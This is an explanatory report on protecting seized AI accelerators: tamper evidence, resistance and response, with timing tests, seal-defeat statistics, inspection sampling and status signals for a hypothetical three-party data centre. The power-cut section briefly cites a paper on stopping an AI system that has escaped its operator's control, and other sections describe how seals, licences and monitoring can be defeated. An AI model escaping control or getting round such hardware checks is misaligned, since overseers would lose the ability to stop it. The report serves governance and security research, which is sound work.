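# Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response for seized AI hardware

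## What seizure changes, and three kinds of protection

Tamper protection secures hardware against attackers who can physically touch it. In AI, it mainly concerns accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic of AI models (such as data-centre GPUs), and the memory packaged beside them. Tamper evidence leaves marks that an inspector can find later. Tamper resistance makes interference slower and more expensive. Tamper response reacts to interference by erasing keys or disabling the chip. The hardest case for all three is a seizure, when someone takes physical control of the hardware against the will of others who share authority over it.

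Suppose two governments and a company jointly pay for a powerful model and agree that nobody may run it unless all three approve. Each keeps a secret signing key on its own premises. The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored in a data centre in one of the two countries, where the machines start a job only if it carries three valid signatures. The arrangement works for two years, until the host government falls out with its partners and sends troops to occupy the building. The staff leave, and the host's engineers start working on the machines.

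The example is invented, but people have proposed arrangements like it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described accelerators that could require several states' approval before a large new training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that nobody had implemented a detailed design.

### Why the rule depends on the machine

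The troops have not captured the two missing signing keys, which are in other countries. The host cannot forge its partners' approval either, because only the owner of a private key can produce a valid digital signature, although anybody with the matching public key can check one. But the host can attack the machine that checks the signatures. That machine enforces the rule "three signatures or no job" using stored instructions and public keys. If the host can alter those, or get the weights out by a route that avoids them, it no longer needs its partners' signatures.

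Seizure puts the host in a new position. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that a government with a legal claim to jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control the infrastructure or the data in it. Sending in troops gives the host control of the infrastructure, but whether it also gets the data depends on how well the hardware protects its secrets from people with physical access.

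Some ways of sharing control rely less on any one machine. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) discusses splitting a model so that each party holds part of its weights. A seized data centre would then contain only the host's part, though the host might be able to reconstruct the rest by further training, and there is little research on how much training that would take. The parties could also keep the numbers encrypted throughout the computation, but this makes it about a hundred times slower. The remaining option is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that runs a known program and gives outsiders evidence of which program it is. Cloud companies already use TEEs to process customers' data without being able to read it.

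Current TEEs require trust that whoever has physical access will not attack them, according to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024). Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observed that Nvidia did not claim that its TEE for accelerators would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. This is understandable, because chip security developed largely to protect a device's user from other people, and in a seizure the user is the attacker.

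### What the holder has

After a seizure, the party in possession (the holder) has a building full of racks. Each rack contains servers, and each server contains several accelerators along with ordinary processors and network cards. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, a server tray carries four accelerators and the whole system has 72. Inside each accelerator, a piece of silicon called the die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to it hold the weights while the model runs. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, Nvidia's H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second between the die and this memory, more than twenty times what the chip can exchange with the wider data-centre network.

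The remaining parts, firmware and device keys, control who can use the others. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a component. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, an explainer from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, describes how manufacturers embed a secret key in the hardware and surround it with logic for using it. The key and logic together form the root of trust, which checks the firmware when the chip powers up. A chip with Secure Boot runs only firmware the manufacturer has signed. Device keys are the secret keys inside a particular chip. They let the chip sign statements about its own condition and decrypt data meant only for it, so stored weights can stay encrypted until an approved device needs them.

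| Part | What the holder has after the seizure |
|---|---|
| Racks and servers | All of them, with power and cooling if the building is intact |
| Accelerator die | The chip, and its computing capacity whenever it accepts a job |
| High-bandwidth memory | The memory, with weights in it if a job is running |
| Firmware | The installed version, without the manufacturer's key for signing a changed one |
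| Root of trust | The circuit, with its checks still in force |
| Device keys | The chips that contain them, but no copy of the keys |
| Encrypted weights | The files, unreadable without a key |
| Other parties' signing keys | Nothing |

The seized hardware contains everything the holder still lacks, except the partners' and the manufacturer's signing keys. Encryption alone cannot protect what is inside, because an accelerator has to compute on unencrypted numbers. For that reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting model weights, extends tamper protection to every place where confidential data exists in readable form, not only the root of trust. Designers can reduce the number of such places, for example by encrypting all traffic to and from the high-bandwidth memory, but the die would still handle unencrypted numbers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that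 encrypting this memory traffic would take about 11% of an H100's computing power, compared with roughly 0.5% for traffic to the wider network.

The holder's goal also matters. The holder may need to defeat only one device to steal the weights, but thousands to use the data centre's computing capacity in defiance of the rule, one after another if the attack is physical. A protection that held on 99 accelerators out of 100 would leave the holder with very little usable capacity, but it would still have failed completely to protect the weights if their key could be extracted from the hundredth.

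### Evidence, resistance and response

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, define the three protections as follows:

- Tamper-evident measures do not prevent tampering, but they let an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened.
- Tamper-resistant measures raise the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some attackers, though not of all the relevant ones.
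- Tamper-respondent measures act on tampering once the device has detected it, for instance by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure.

They reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that make tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. Both "resistant" and "proof" therefore depend on which attackers are considered. The same box can be tamper-proof against burglars but only tamper-resistant against an army, so readers can't judge either claim unless it lists the attackers.

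A hardware security module, a small computer built to keep cryptographic keys safe, can have one of the three kinds of protection without the others. Suppose one in the seized data centre holds the key to the weights, and its only protection is a thin case coated in white paint that bleeds red when cut. *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, an IBM survey by Weingart from 2000, mentions this technique. A thief would have the key within minutes. The paint would only show the next inspector that someone had cut the case, so it achieves nothing if nobody ever inspects the module.

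A thick steel case without tamper-evident paint provides tamper resistance. A thief needs heavy tools and much more time to open it, but if the thief repairs it neatly, the owner may never learn of the loss. A thin case can provide tamper response if it has a sensor, a battery and a circuit that erases the key when the case opens. The thief gets in at once but finds nothing worth taking. However, an inspector who finds the module dead and its case closed cannot easily tell an attack from a flat battery.

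Weingart likens resistance to a bank vault and response to a burglar alarm, and recommends layering more than one kind of protection. For example, if a resistant case takes several days to break into, covering it with tamper-evident material lets a regular audit catch the attack before it succeeds. The US Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper* instead divides the field into deterring, impeding, detecting and responding. "Detecting" could cover both a sensor that trips during the break-in and an inspector who finds a broken seal a month later. The difference matters for seized hardware because only the sensor works when the inspector cannot reach the machine.

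The troops in the example change how useful each protection is. Seals would show the partners something they already know. Steel delays the holder, which helps only if someone outside can act before the holder gets through. The hardware can erase the key with no one on site, so protection after a seizure depends mostly on tamper response, and on whether it finishes before the holder can stop it.

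### Adversaries who do not mind being seen

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers sorted the situations that protected chips may face into three settings in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the definitions quoted by O'Gara and colleagues, attackers in the minimally adversarial setting spend little and are very averse to discovery. In the covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to escape detection. In the openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and are "indifferent to this being discovered."

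Petrie and Aarne suggest that a company that cheats its regulator can probably trust only a few employees with the secret. They suggest that a state that cheats on a treaty might involve hundreds of specialists, and one that breaks the treaty openly might assign thousands of technical experts to find flaws.

A host government that sends in troops belongs in the open setting. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) uses the same case as its most ambitious threat model, in which a state with physical access to the chips overtly tries to unlock them. The three settings tie the attacker's budget to its indifference to detection, but the two don't always go together. A militia that overran a data centre would act as openly as a state but be much less capable. A specification for the three-party case has to assume a capable attacker.

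Much ordinary protection stops working when an attacker has seized the hardware openly and no longer needs to hide tampering. CNAS suggests that tamper evidence could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible, and Petrie and Aarne consider it enough for verification, where the aim is to detect cheating. Both positions assume that the attacker has something to lose from being discovered. For promises about future use, which an open adversary could simply break, Petrie and Aarne ask for an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the usage rule or extract the keys.

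Seizure may nonetheless begin covertly. A government planning one has good reason to hide its plans until the day, and can first study accelerators of the same model or interfere with a few of those already installed. Tampering could also happen before installation. Petrie and Aarne warn that states under verification may help design and manufacture the protective equipment, and that weaknesses planted at that stage could be very hard to rule out. Flashbots estimates that up to ten parties may gain access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available countermeasures and found none sufficient alone. Tamper evidence is therefore still useful, mostly before the troops arrive. While the partners can still send someone to inspect the hardware, a broken seal may be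 their first sign of what the host intends.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would build rule checking and its physical protection into the same device. Petrie and colleagues describe a guarantee processor that sits between the accelerator and the outside world and checks the data and instructions that pass against a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to change those rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If it detects tampering, it wipes their secrets, including the key the device uses to sign its claims, and it could also permanently disable the accelerator. In the three-party example, the guarantee processor would check the signatures, and the enclosure would keep the host's engineers away from it. Petrie and colleagues call this enclosure tamper-proof, but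 in the technical companion report, Petrie and Aarne say they think states can likely compromise the best secure enclosures that exist today, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate.

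## Setting the requirement: how fast others must be able to act

Physical protection that a state can probably defeat is useful mainly for the delay it causes. A delay of three weeks is plenty if the partners can stop the host within days, but far too short if they need two months. Whoever specifies the protection has to know how fast the partners can act before deciding how strong it must be.

### The timing test

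The requirement depends on four durations:

- Detection delay is the time from the start of the tampering until the other parties learn of it.
- Response time runs from then until their response actually stops the holder. It includes the time they spend agreeing on what to do.
- Defeat time is how long the holder needs to get past the protection.
- Use time is how long the holder then needs to do what the other parties fear, such as training a forbidden model.

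Evidence of tampering can prevent the feared act only if:

detection delay + response time < defeat time + use time

As an invented example, suppose that inspectors visit the three-party data centre every 30 days and that the partners' response takes 60 days to take effect. The host needs 21 days to defeat the protection and 30 days to use the system, or 51 days in total. If the host starts just after an inspector leaves, the next visit is 30 days away and the response takes effect after 90 days. The host finishes 39 days before then.

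This arrangement would fail even with instant detection, because the partners would need 60 days to respond and would have only 51. An open seizure is such a case, since everybody can see the troops. To pass the test, the partners would have to respond in under 51 days or install protection that lasts more than 30 days instead of 21. If they relied on the monthly inspections to detect tampering, the protection would have to last more than 60 days.

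Use time varies widely depending on what the partners fear the host will do. Petrie and Aarne cite training times of 54 days for Meta's Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s and 56 days for DeepSeek's V3 on 2,048 of the slower H800s. A host training a model on that scale would give its partners about eight weeks to act. Running a finished model to plan an attack might take hours. If the partners fear theft of the weights, they should set use time to zero, because they cannot recall a copy. The comparison is then 60 days against 21.

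Defeat time can also shrink. A host that has practised on accelerators of the same model might need two days for a job that would take a newcomer 21 days. But if the host needs the whole data centre's capacity, the partners have longer to act than the defeat time for a single device.

### Putting the response inside the device

Suppose that, within one second, a sensor in the enclosure detects the intrusion and a circuit erases the key to the weights. The calculation no longer includes the partners' 60 days, and nobody has to hold a vote or get a judge's approval.

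An erasure circuit inside the enclosure also has less time to act than outside parties do. They can still act after the host gets through the enclosure, but by then the host controls the circuit, so the 30 days of use time no longer help. Once the sensor trips, the circuit has to finish the erasure before the host could stop it, which may be seconds later. If the host can get in without tripping the sensor, the speed of the erasure doesn't matter. A thick barrier is therefore most useful behind the sensor, where it delays the intruder while the circuit works.

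An operating licence combines an outside decision with a response in the device. CNAS describes a security module that lets a chip run only while it has a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. After a seizure, the partners would stop renewing it. The licence term has to be shorter than the time the host needs to defeat the licence check. A seven-day licence would stop the chips within a week, well before the host defeated the check on day 21. A 30-day licence might still be valid on that day, and its expiry would then have no effect.

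In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat this as a political choice. They suggest that if states find it intolerable for stolen hardware to keep working, data centres might install mechanisms that make physically seized machines unusable. They compare these mechanisms to permissive action links, the locks that stop unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. However, such a device acts without consulting anyone, so a false alarm could destroy the partners' own keys or chips.

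### What the other parties can still do

The 60 days in the example stand for the time the partners would need to carry out whatever action is open to them from outside. The table lists the main options with rough planning times. A specification would have to replace these with figures for its own case.

| Response | Time until it affects the holder | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse signatures, keys or licences | At once, or when the current licence expires | Works only while the device still checks for them |
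| Withhold updates | When the installed rules expire, if they ever do | Chips without an expiry date keep running |
| Withhold spare parts | Weeks to months | The holder can strip some machines to repair others |
| Withhold new accelerators | Years | The seized ones remain useful |
| Cut the network | Hours to weeks | A model can still run on site |
| Cut the power | Hours to months | The site may generate its own |
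| Impose sanctions | Months to years | The holder may accept the cost |
| Use force | Hours to weeks | It may start a war or destroy the hardware |

Refusing to renew a licence is the only fast option in the table that needs neither the host's cooperation nor an attack on its territory. Withholding updates works similarly if the partners gave the device's rules an expiry date in advance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses such rules. When they expire, the device falls back to a more restrictive set. Without an expiry date, withholding updates only leaves known security flaws unrepaired, which helps an attacker.

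A shortage of parts would hurt a large training run first. Over those 54 days Meta had 466 interruptions, and it attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. A host that only wanted to run a finished model on a few servers could keep going for a long time without new parts. Refusing to sell the host newer chips would take even longer to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that an accelerator generation remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears.

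The partners also need time to decide. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, points out that the organisation with technical control over a shutdown mechanism may be neither the technology's developer nor its owner. Somebody has to work out which mechanism would stop the incident, who controls it and how to reach them, then check that it worked. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) found that US lawmakers' proposals left unclear who may order a shutdown and when it is justified. Partners who settle these questions in their original agreement can avoid spending time on them during an incident.

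### How slowly a government can cut the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power to a data centre quickly. The paper considers an AI system that has escaped its operator's control rather than a seizure, but in both cases officials have to stop machines without the help of the people running them.

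They rank grid disconnection last of six responses, after monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the building by its operator, and forced disconnection from the network. A seizure removes several of these, because the holder now runs the building and can block the developer's remote controls. Forced network disconnection requires reaching many private companies, and it can fail if one connection is missed. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for disconnecting an industrial facility urgently. If the firms involved refuse to act, the realistic route is a court order, which takes time.

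Even a successful disconnection from the grid may not stop the machines. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. In the summer of 2024, 60 data centres near Washington switched abruptly to their own generators after voltage fluctuations, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. In July 2026, the US Energy Department asked data centres to use their backup generators so that East Coast residents could run their air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Some sites use on-site power as more than a backup. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines supply that data centre's expansion.

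A dispute in New Jersey suggests how fast officials move against such equipment. The state found that a data centre in Vineland was running 62 generators without permits. Morales (2026), in *New Jersey hits Microsoft-linked AI data center with record fine*, reports a $1.07 million fine and a 45-day deadline to shut them down. According to Outrider's *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal*, the order came less than a month after journalists first exposed the generators. The 45 days alone would use up most of the 51 days in the example.

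That was ordinary environmental enforcement, and officials would surely act faster in an emergency. Colgan and colleagues accept that a government facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard legal obstacles. They worry about moderately dangerous cases, where those obstacles would still apply.

The partners in the three-party example are in a weaker position than any US official, because they have no authority over the host's grid. They could cut the power only through sabotage or an attack. If a militia had seized the building instead, the host government might be willing to help, and its electricity law would then matter. But a power cut would come too late once the weights had left the site. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the holder could run it in many smaller and less visible places.

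### Timely detection in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on a similar timing problem since the 1970s. Its inspectors check that states do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants into weapons. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the official objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

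To decide what counts as timely, the agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon, which it calls the conversion time. The table lists these estimates alongside the detection goals that Cochran reported for states the agency had not yet cleared of undeclared nuclear activity.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
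| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimates assume a state that already has the necessary facilities, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has built the rest of the bomb. Cochran found the shortest estimate reasonable because in 1945 Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

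Cochran objected to the goals instead. Under a goal of detection within one month, a state with plutonium metal could finish the weapon's parts about three weeks before the deadline. Cochran also considered a month too short for diplomacy, because it would not even give the agency's staff time to report to its board and the board time to report to the UN Security Council. Actual inspections were less frequent than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted.

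The agency compares detection time with conversion time and leaves out the time governments need to respond. Its goals can be defended on two grounds, though neither shortens that response time. Conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, and few states would have everything ready on the first day. Fear of discovery may also deter a state even if inspectors would arrive too late to stop it.

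The method still transfers well to AI hardware. A specification can assume that the holder has the tools, has rehearsed on identical accelerators and has its software ready. It can also set different time limits according to what each machine contains. A server with unencrypted weights in memory needs a limit of seconds or minutes, while one with only encrypted files can have a longer limit if the key is stored elsewhere. However, stolen weights are harder to detect than diverted plutonium, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, while diversion leaves a shortage of plutonium that inspectors can measure later.

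### Four threat models

How much of the timing test applies depends on the attacker. For flexHEG devices, Petrie and Aarne distinguish four situations.

| Situation | Attacker | What the protection must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | A company cheating its regulator in secret | Make tampering visible to random inspections |
| Treaty verification | A state cheating in secret | Make tampering with many devices visible, even to a state that helped design them |
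| Treaty enforcement | A state cheating in secret or breaking the treaty openly | Disable the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the rules |
| Defence against theft | Outsiders or disloyal employees | Keep secrets safe on every single device |

In domestic oversight, the regulator can act slowly because a company that has broken the rule still has assets, managers and a licence to lose. Punishment can therefore work even if prevention fails. The need for secrecy also limits what a company can do. Petrie and Aarne point to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees and is one of the larger known deceptions of this type. A company might tamper with a few accelerators and report them lost, but it could not plausibly do the same with a whole data centre.

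A state under treaty verification also has to hide what it is doing, because the other parties would learn what they wanted to know if it openly refused inspection. It can hide far more skillfully than a company can, so the inspectors need help from intelligence agencies.

Treaty enforcement is harder because the state may stop hiding. If its experts find a flaw in the firmware, they might unlock every chip at once. If they have to modify each chip by hand, their progress depends on their equipment, the time per chip and how often the modification fails. A self-disabling device can also threaten an honest owner, because another state might plant a hidden way to sabotage the accelerators, much as the Stuxnet operation did with malicious software. A host will therefore want to inspect any such device before letting it into the building.

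The three-party example combines treaty enforcement with defence against theft, so it must meet the strictest requirement of each. The response must come before the bypass, and this must hold for every device that could reveal the key.

Petrie and Aarne would accept imperfect security as long as circumvention is not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. That standard is sensible for a treaty with many members, but a specification for seized hardware has to account for the particular state that hosts it, at the time when that state would gain most from circumvention.

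### When evidence is enough

The timing test concerns stopping an act, but evidence can also deter one. Aarne and Petrie make the strongest version of this argument, about an agreement between two rival blocs to limit AI development. If one side cheats and the other finds out, the other drops its own restrictions too. It needs no court order or blockade to do so, and it does not have to stop the cheating, only avoid falling too far behind.

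In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an unrestricted race is worth W, and losing it is worth 0. The race ends in catastrophe for both with probability c. If there is no catastrophe, the side that cheated first wins with probability p. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

W × (1 − c) × p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only when p exceeds 0.74. Quick detection keeps p close to 0.5 because the cheater gets little head start. But for a more ambitious actor, to whom winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 0.56. In the model, defeat by a rival is no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic and can make cheating look less tempting than it is.

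They even argue that an agreement based on verification alone may be more stable than one that the chips enforce. If a state secretly learns to defeat the enforcement, its rivals remain bound by their own chips and need time to free themselves, whereas under verification alone they can respond at once.

The argument fails if the cheat could do something decisive within hours, before anyone could respond. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find this particularly plausible. They worried more that the agreement would suddenly collapse and everybody would redirect large amounts of unrestricted computing power to dangerous work. The three-party example is also weaker because the host has taken the shared machines, so its partners cannot match it unless they have enough accelerators elsewhere.

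Evidence found before a seizure also gives the partners a head start. Suppose an inspector finds a broken seal 40 days before the troops arrive, and the partners begin their 60-day response that day. When the seizure happens, they need only 20 more days, while the host needs 51. They could also remove the weights while their own staff still have access. Seals cannot reveal the host's work on accelerators it bought elsewhere, but they make it harder for the host to rehearse on the installed machines. Harack and colleagues say that most tamper-evident features do not weaken the inspected party's own security, so a host has less reason to refuse them than to refuse a device that can disable its chips.

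Finally, if the partners get the building back, they have to decide which accelerators they can trust with new keys, since a host that had extracted a device's signing key could forge statements about that device's condition. If the seals are good enough to show which units were opened, the partners can quarantine those and test the rest instead of scrapping everything. A host that wanted to rejoin the agreement could speed this up by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for states that have broken an agreement.

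## Getting evidence of tampering: seals, inspections and status signals

The partners in the three-party example can look for tampering by sealing the machines, watching the building, inspecting a sample of devices, or requiring every device to report regularly that it is intact. The table lists these methods roughly in order of effort.

| Method | What it records | Who must reach the site | After an open seizure |
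|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and marked surfaces | That someone opened a unit, but not when or why | Inspectors, for every check | The holder can break them freely; they are useful again only if the partners return |
| Cameras and access logs | Who went near which machine, and when | Technicians, to install and test them | The holder switches them off; copies already sent elsewhere survive |
| Inspection of a sample | The condition of the chosen devices on that day | Inspectors with tools, at short notice | Inspections stop |
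| Status signals | That a device's sensors had found nothing when it last reported | Nobody, until a device goes silent | The holder can silence every device by cutting the network |

### Seals and marked surfaces

A seal carries a unique identifier, such as a serial number, so that inspectors can recognise a replacement. A marked surface instead has a random pattern, such as the arrangement of particles in a coating. Inspectors photograph the pattern at installation and check the surface against the photograph on each visit.

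According to *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010), an attacker must open and reseal a seal undetected to defeat it. Tearing the seal off does not count, because the next inspector would see that it was missing.

Roger Johnston's team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, two US national laboratories, spent years testing whether seals could be defeated in this sense. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reports that they learned to defeat all 94 designs in an early study. Defeating a seal took between three seconds and two hours, and four minutes on average, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Paying a dollar more for a seal added less than a second to the time needed to defeat it. The team then tested many more designs, and *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports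 that low-tech methods again defeated every one quickly.

By 2010 the team had results for 244 designs, 19% of which played a role in nuclear safeguards.

| Result for 244 seal designs | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The inspectors were a weakness too. At a 2006 symposium, 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than random guessing in a test with packages that a college student had tampered with. Johnston and Warner concluded that most attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures, but that these work only if the people who install and inspect the seals know the weaknesses and have practised looking for them. The 2002 study found that users almost never adopted such countermeasures.

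Johnston and Warner also designed "anti-evidence" seals, which start with a secret known only to the inspector and erase it when someone opens the container. If the secret is missing, the inspector knows that something happened. A conventional seal has to preserve its evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to remove it. One prototype of the anti-evidence seal used about $6 worth of parts. Its designers listed battery life, false alarms and intruders who get past the sensors as open problems. Such a seal could help partners who recover a seized building, since a device that still holds its secret is less likely to have been opened.

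These results mean that an ordinary, intact seal is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the single server that holds the key to the weights. Seals would not make tampering with many machines slow either, since one person taking 43 seconds per seal could defeat 1,000 in 12 hours. But the intruder would also have to take 1,000 accelerators out of service and work on them unnoticed, with a chance of making a mistake on each. Petrie and Aarne think that even seals with known weaknesses would probably be difficult to defeat on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection. That is a judgement about whole sites, whereas Johnston's team tested individual designs.

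### Cameras and access logs

Data centres typically already have cameras running around the clock, as Petrie and Aarne point out. But the cameras belong to the host, and the partners need a record that the host cannot secretly edit. A live feed would provide one, but it would also show the partners the host's staff and equipment. The host could instead keep the footage and send the partners a cryptographic hash of each hour, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The partners could later ask for any hour of footage and check it against its hash. The same method works for door logs and maintenance records. Inspectors can compare these with each other and should visit any rack that someone opened on a day with no scheduled repair.

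Johnston and Warner advise that anyone who cannot respond immediately does not need a real-time alarm. If the partners' only response takes 60 days, seeing the footage a day late makes little difference. Live monitoring is much more useful if they have staff in the building who could remove a key within minutes.

North Korea showed in 2002 how a state can end such monitoring. On 12 December it told the IAEA that it would restart nuclear facilities it had frozen under an agreement with the United States. Nine days later it cut most of the seals at its Nyongbyon reactor and obstructed the surveillance equipment there (IAEA, 2002). By 24 December it had done the same at three facilities. It then told the inspectors to leave, and they arranged to depart on 31 December.

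Before the inspectors left, they watched officials cover the cameras and turn them to the wall, according to the IAEA. The inspectors managed to take the recordings from all 15 cameras with them. Those recordings could help establish what had happened before the shutdown, but the agency had no camera coverage afterward.

### Inspecting a sample

Physical inspections could start immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but they require access to the data centre. Taking apart every accelerator in a large data centre would be impractical, so inspectors would choose some at random.

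How many they need follows from a standard formula, which Naci Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies to AI hardware. If a fraction p of the devices has been altered and inspectors check n of them, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of devices has been altered, the chance that n randomly chosen devices are all unaltered is (1 − p)^n. With 1% altered and 300 checked, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one altered device is about 95%. The total number of devices hardly affects this result. If 1% of devices were altered in a data centre ten times the size, 300 checks would work almost as well.

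The table gives the results for 100,000 accelerators, assuming that inspectors never check the same one twice.

| Altered accelerators | Found by 300 checks | Found by 3,000 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | Almost certainly | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | 26% | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% | 95,000 |

A small sample will therefore probably expose a host that has altered many accelerators for a large training job. But if the host altered only one to steal a key, inspectors would have to check nearly the whole data centre to have a good chance of finding it, and by then the host would already have the key. Repeating the inspection helps only when the altered accelerators stay in use. If the host left ten altered accelerators in place all year, twelve monthly inspections of 300 accelerators would raise the chance of finding at least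 one from 3% for a single inspection to 30%.

These figures also assume that an inspector who checks an altered device always notices the alteration, which the test with the 71 experts gives good reason to doubt. If inspectors miss half of the alterations, the 95% falls to 78%, and they need about 600 checks to restore it. They also have to choose devices at random, and the host must not learn which ones early enough to swap them. The inventory they choose from should be complete, including devices that the host reports as broken or lost, because the host could otherwise hide altered devices by reporting them that way.

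### Status signals

Inspectors see a device only occasionally, but a status signal can report on it every day or every second. An ordinary alarm sends a message when something goes wrong, and an attacker may be able to block that message. In *Improved Security via “Town Crier” Monitoring*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2003) instead proposed a device that keeps sending "All OK" until its sensors detect an intrusion.

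Inspectors load a list of random codes onto the device at the start and keep a copy. Each message the device sends is the next code on the list. When a sensor trips, the device erases its list, so the intruder cannot continue the sequence. A year of codes at one byte per second takes up only 32 megabytes. The messages contain nothing else, so the host can let them leave a secret site. The device also never has to accept messages from outside. An accelerator could instead sign each message with its device key and erase that key if it detected tampering.

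Johnston and colleagues built two crude prototypes and installed them in a truck. Over 194 hours, the receiver missed one of 697,197 signals, and the system detected all 36 intrusions. However, each intrusion was one person entering the cargo area, and the team attempted no subtle attacks. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the signalling method than for the sensors. An attacker who can get past the sensors and copy the codes or the signing key can keep sending the reassuring messages indefinitely.

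It is harder to decide what a missed signal means. One missed signal in 194 hours is a good record for a truck, but 100,000 devices that signalled every second and missed signals at the same rate would miss about 12,000 a day. Daily signals would reduce that number. Even so, if 0.1% of the devices (an assumed rate) missed theirs on any given day because of failed parts, maintenance or network faults, the partners would have 100 devices to check each day, or 36,500 a year. For comparison, the IAEA carried out just over 3,000 verification activities in the field worldwide in 2024, although one of those can involve far more work than checking an accelerator.

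A host could hide ten altered devices among the 100 that go silent each day. The partners will miss them if they dismiss silence as a fault, but will accuse the host of 100 attacks a day if they treat every silence as an attack. Cankaya describes the same problem for any failed technical check, and recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary faults look like. The parties should also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

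Johnston and colleagues insist that silence must count as an intrusion if it lasts longer than an attacker would reasonably need. A workable rule must also settle several other matters. The table gives invented values for the three-party data centre.

| What the rule must specify | Example |
|---|---|
| How long a device may be silent | 24 hours, because a practised host might need only two days to defeat it |
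| When many silences count as one event | If more than 300 devices go silent together, the partners investigate the whole site |
| Who checks the device, and how soon | The partners' own technicians, within another 24 hours |
| What the device loses in the meantime | It gets no new keys and no shared jobs |
| What counts as an explanation | The device itself, handed over for examination; a written fault report is not enough |
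| What happens if the host refuses the check | The partners treat the device as compromised and begin their response |

The third line is the most expensive because it requires people who live near the site and can enter it every day. Sending the signal over two unrelated channels, as Johnston and colleagues suggest, would reduce false alarms from network faults but not from dead devices.

After an open seizure, the holder can cut the network and silence all 100,000 devices at once. The partners then know they have lost contact but can no longer tell which devices the holder is attacking.

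### Guards and monitored cables instead of trusted chips

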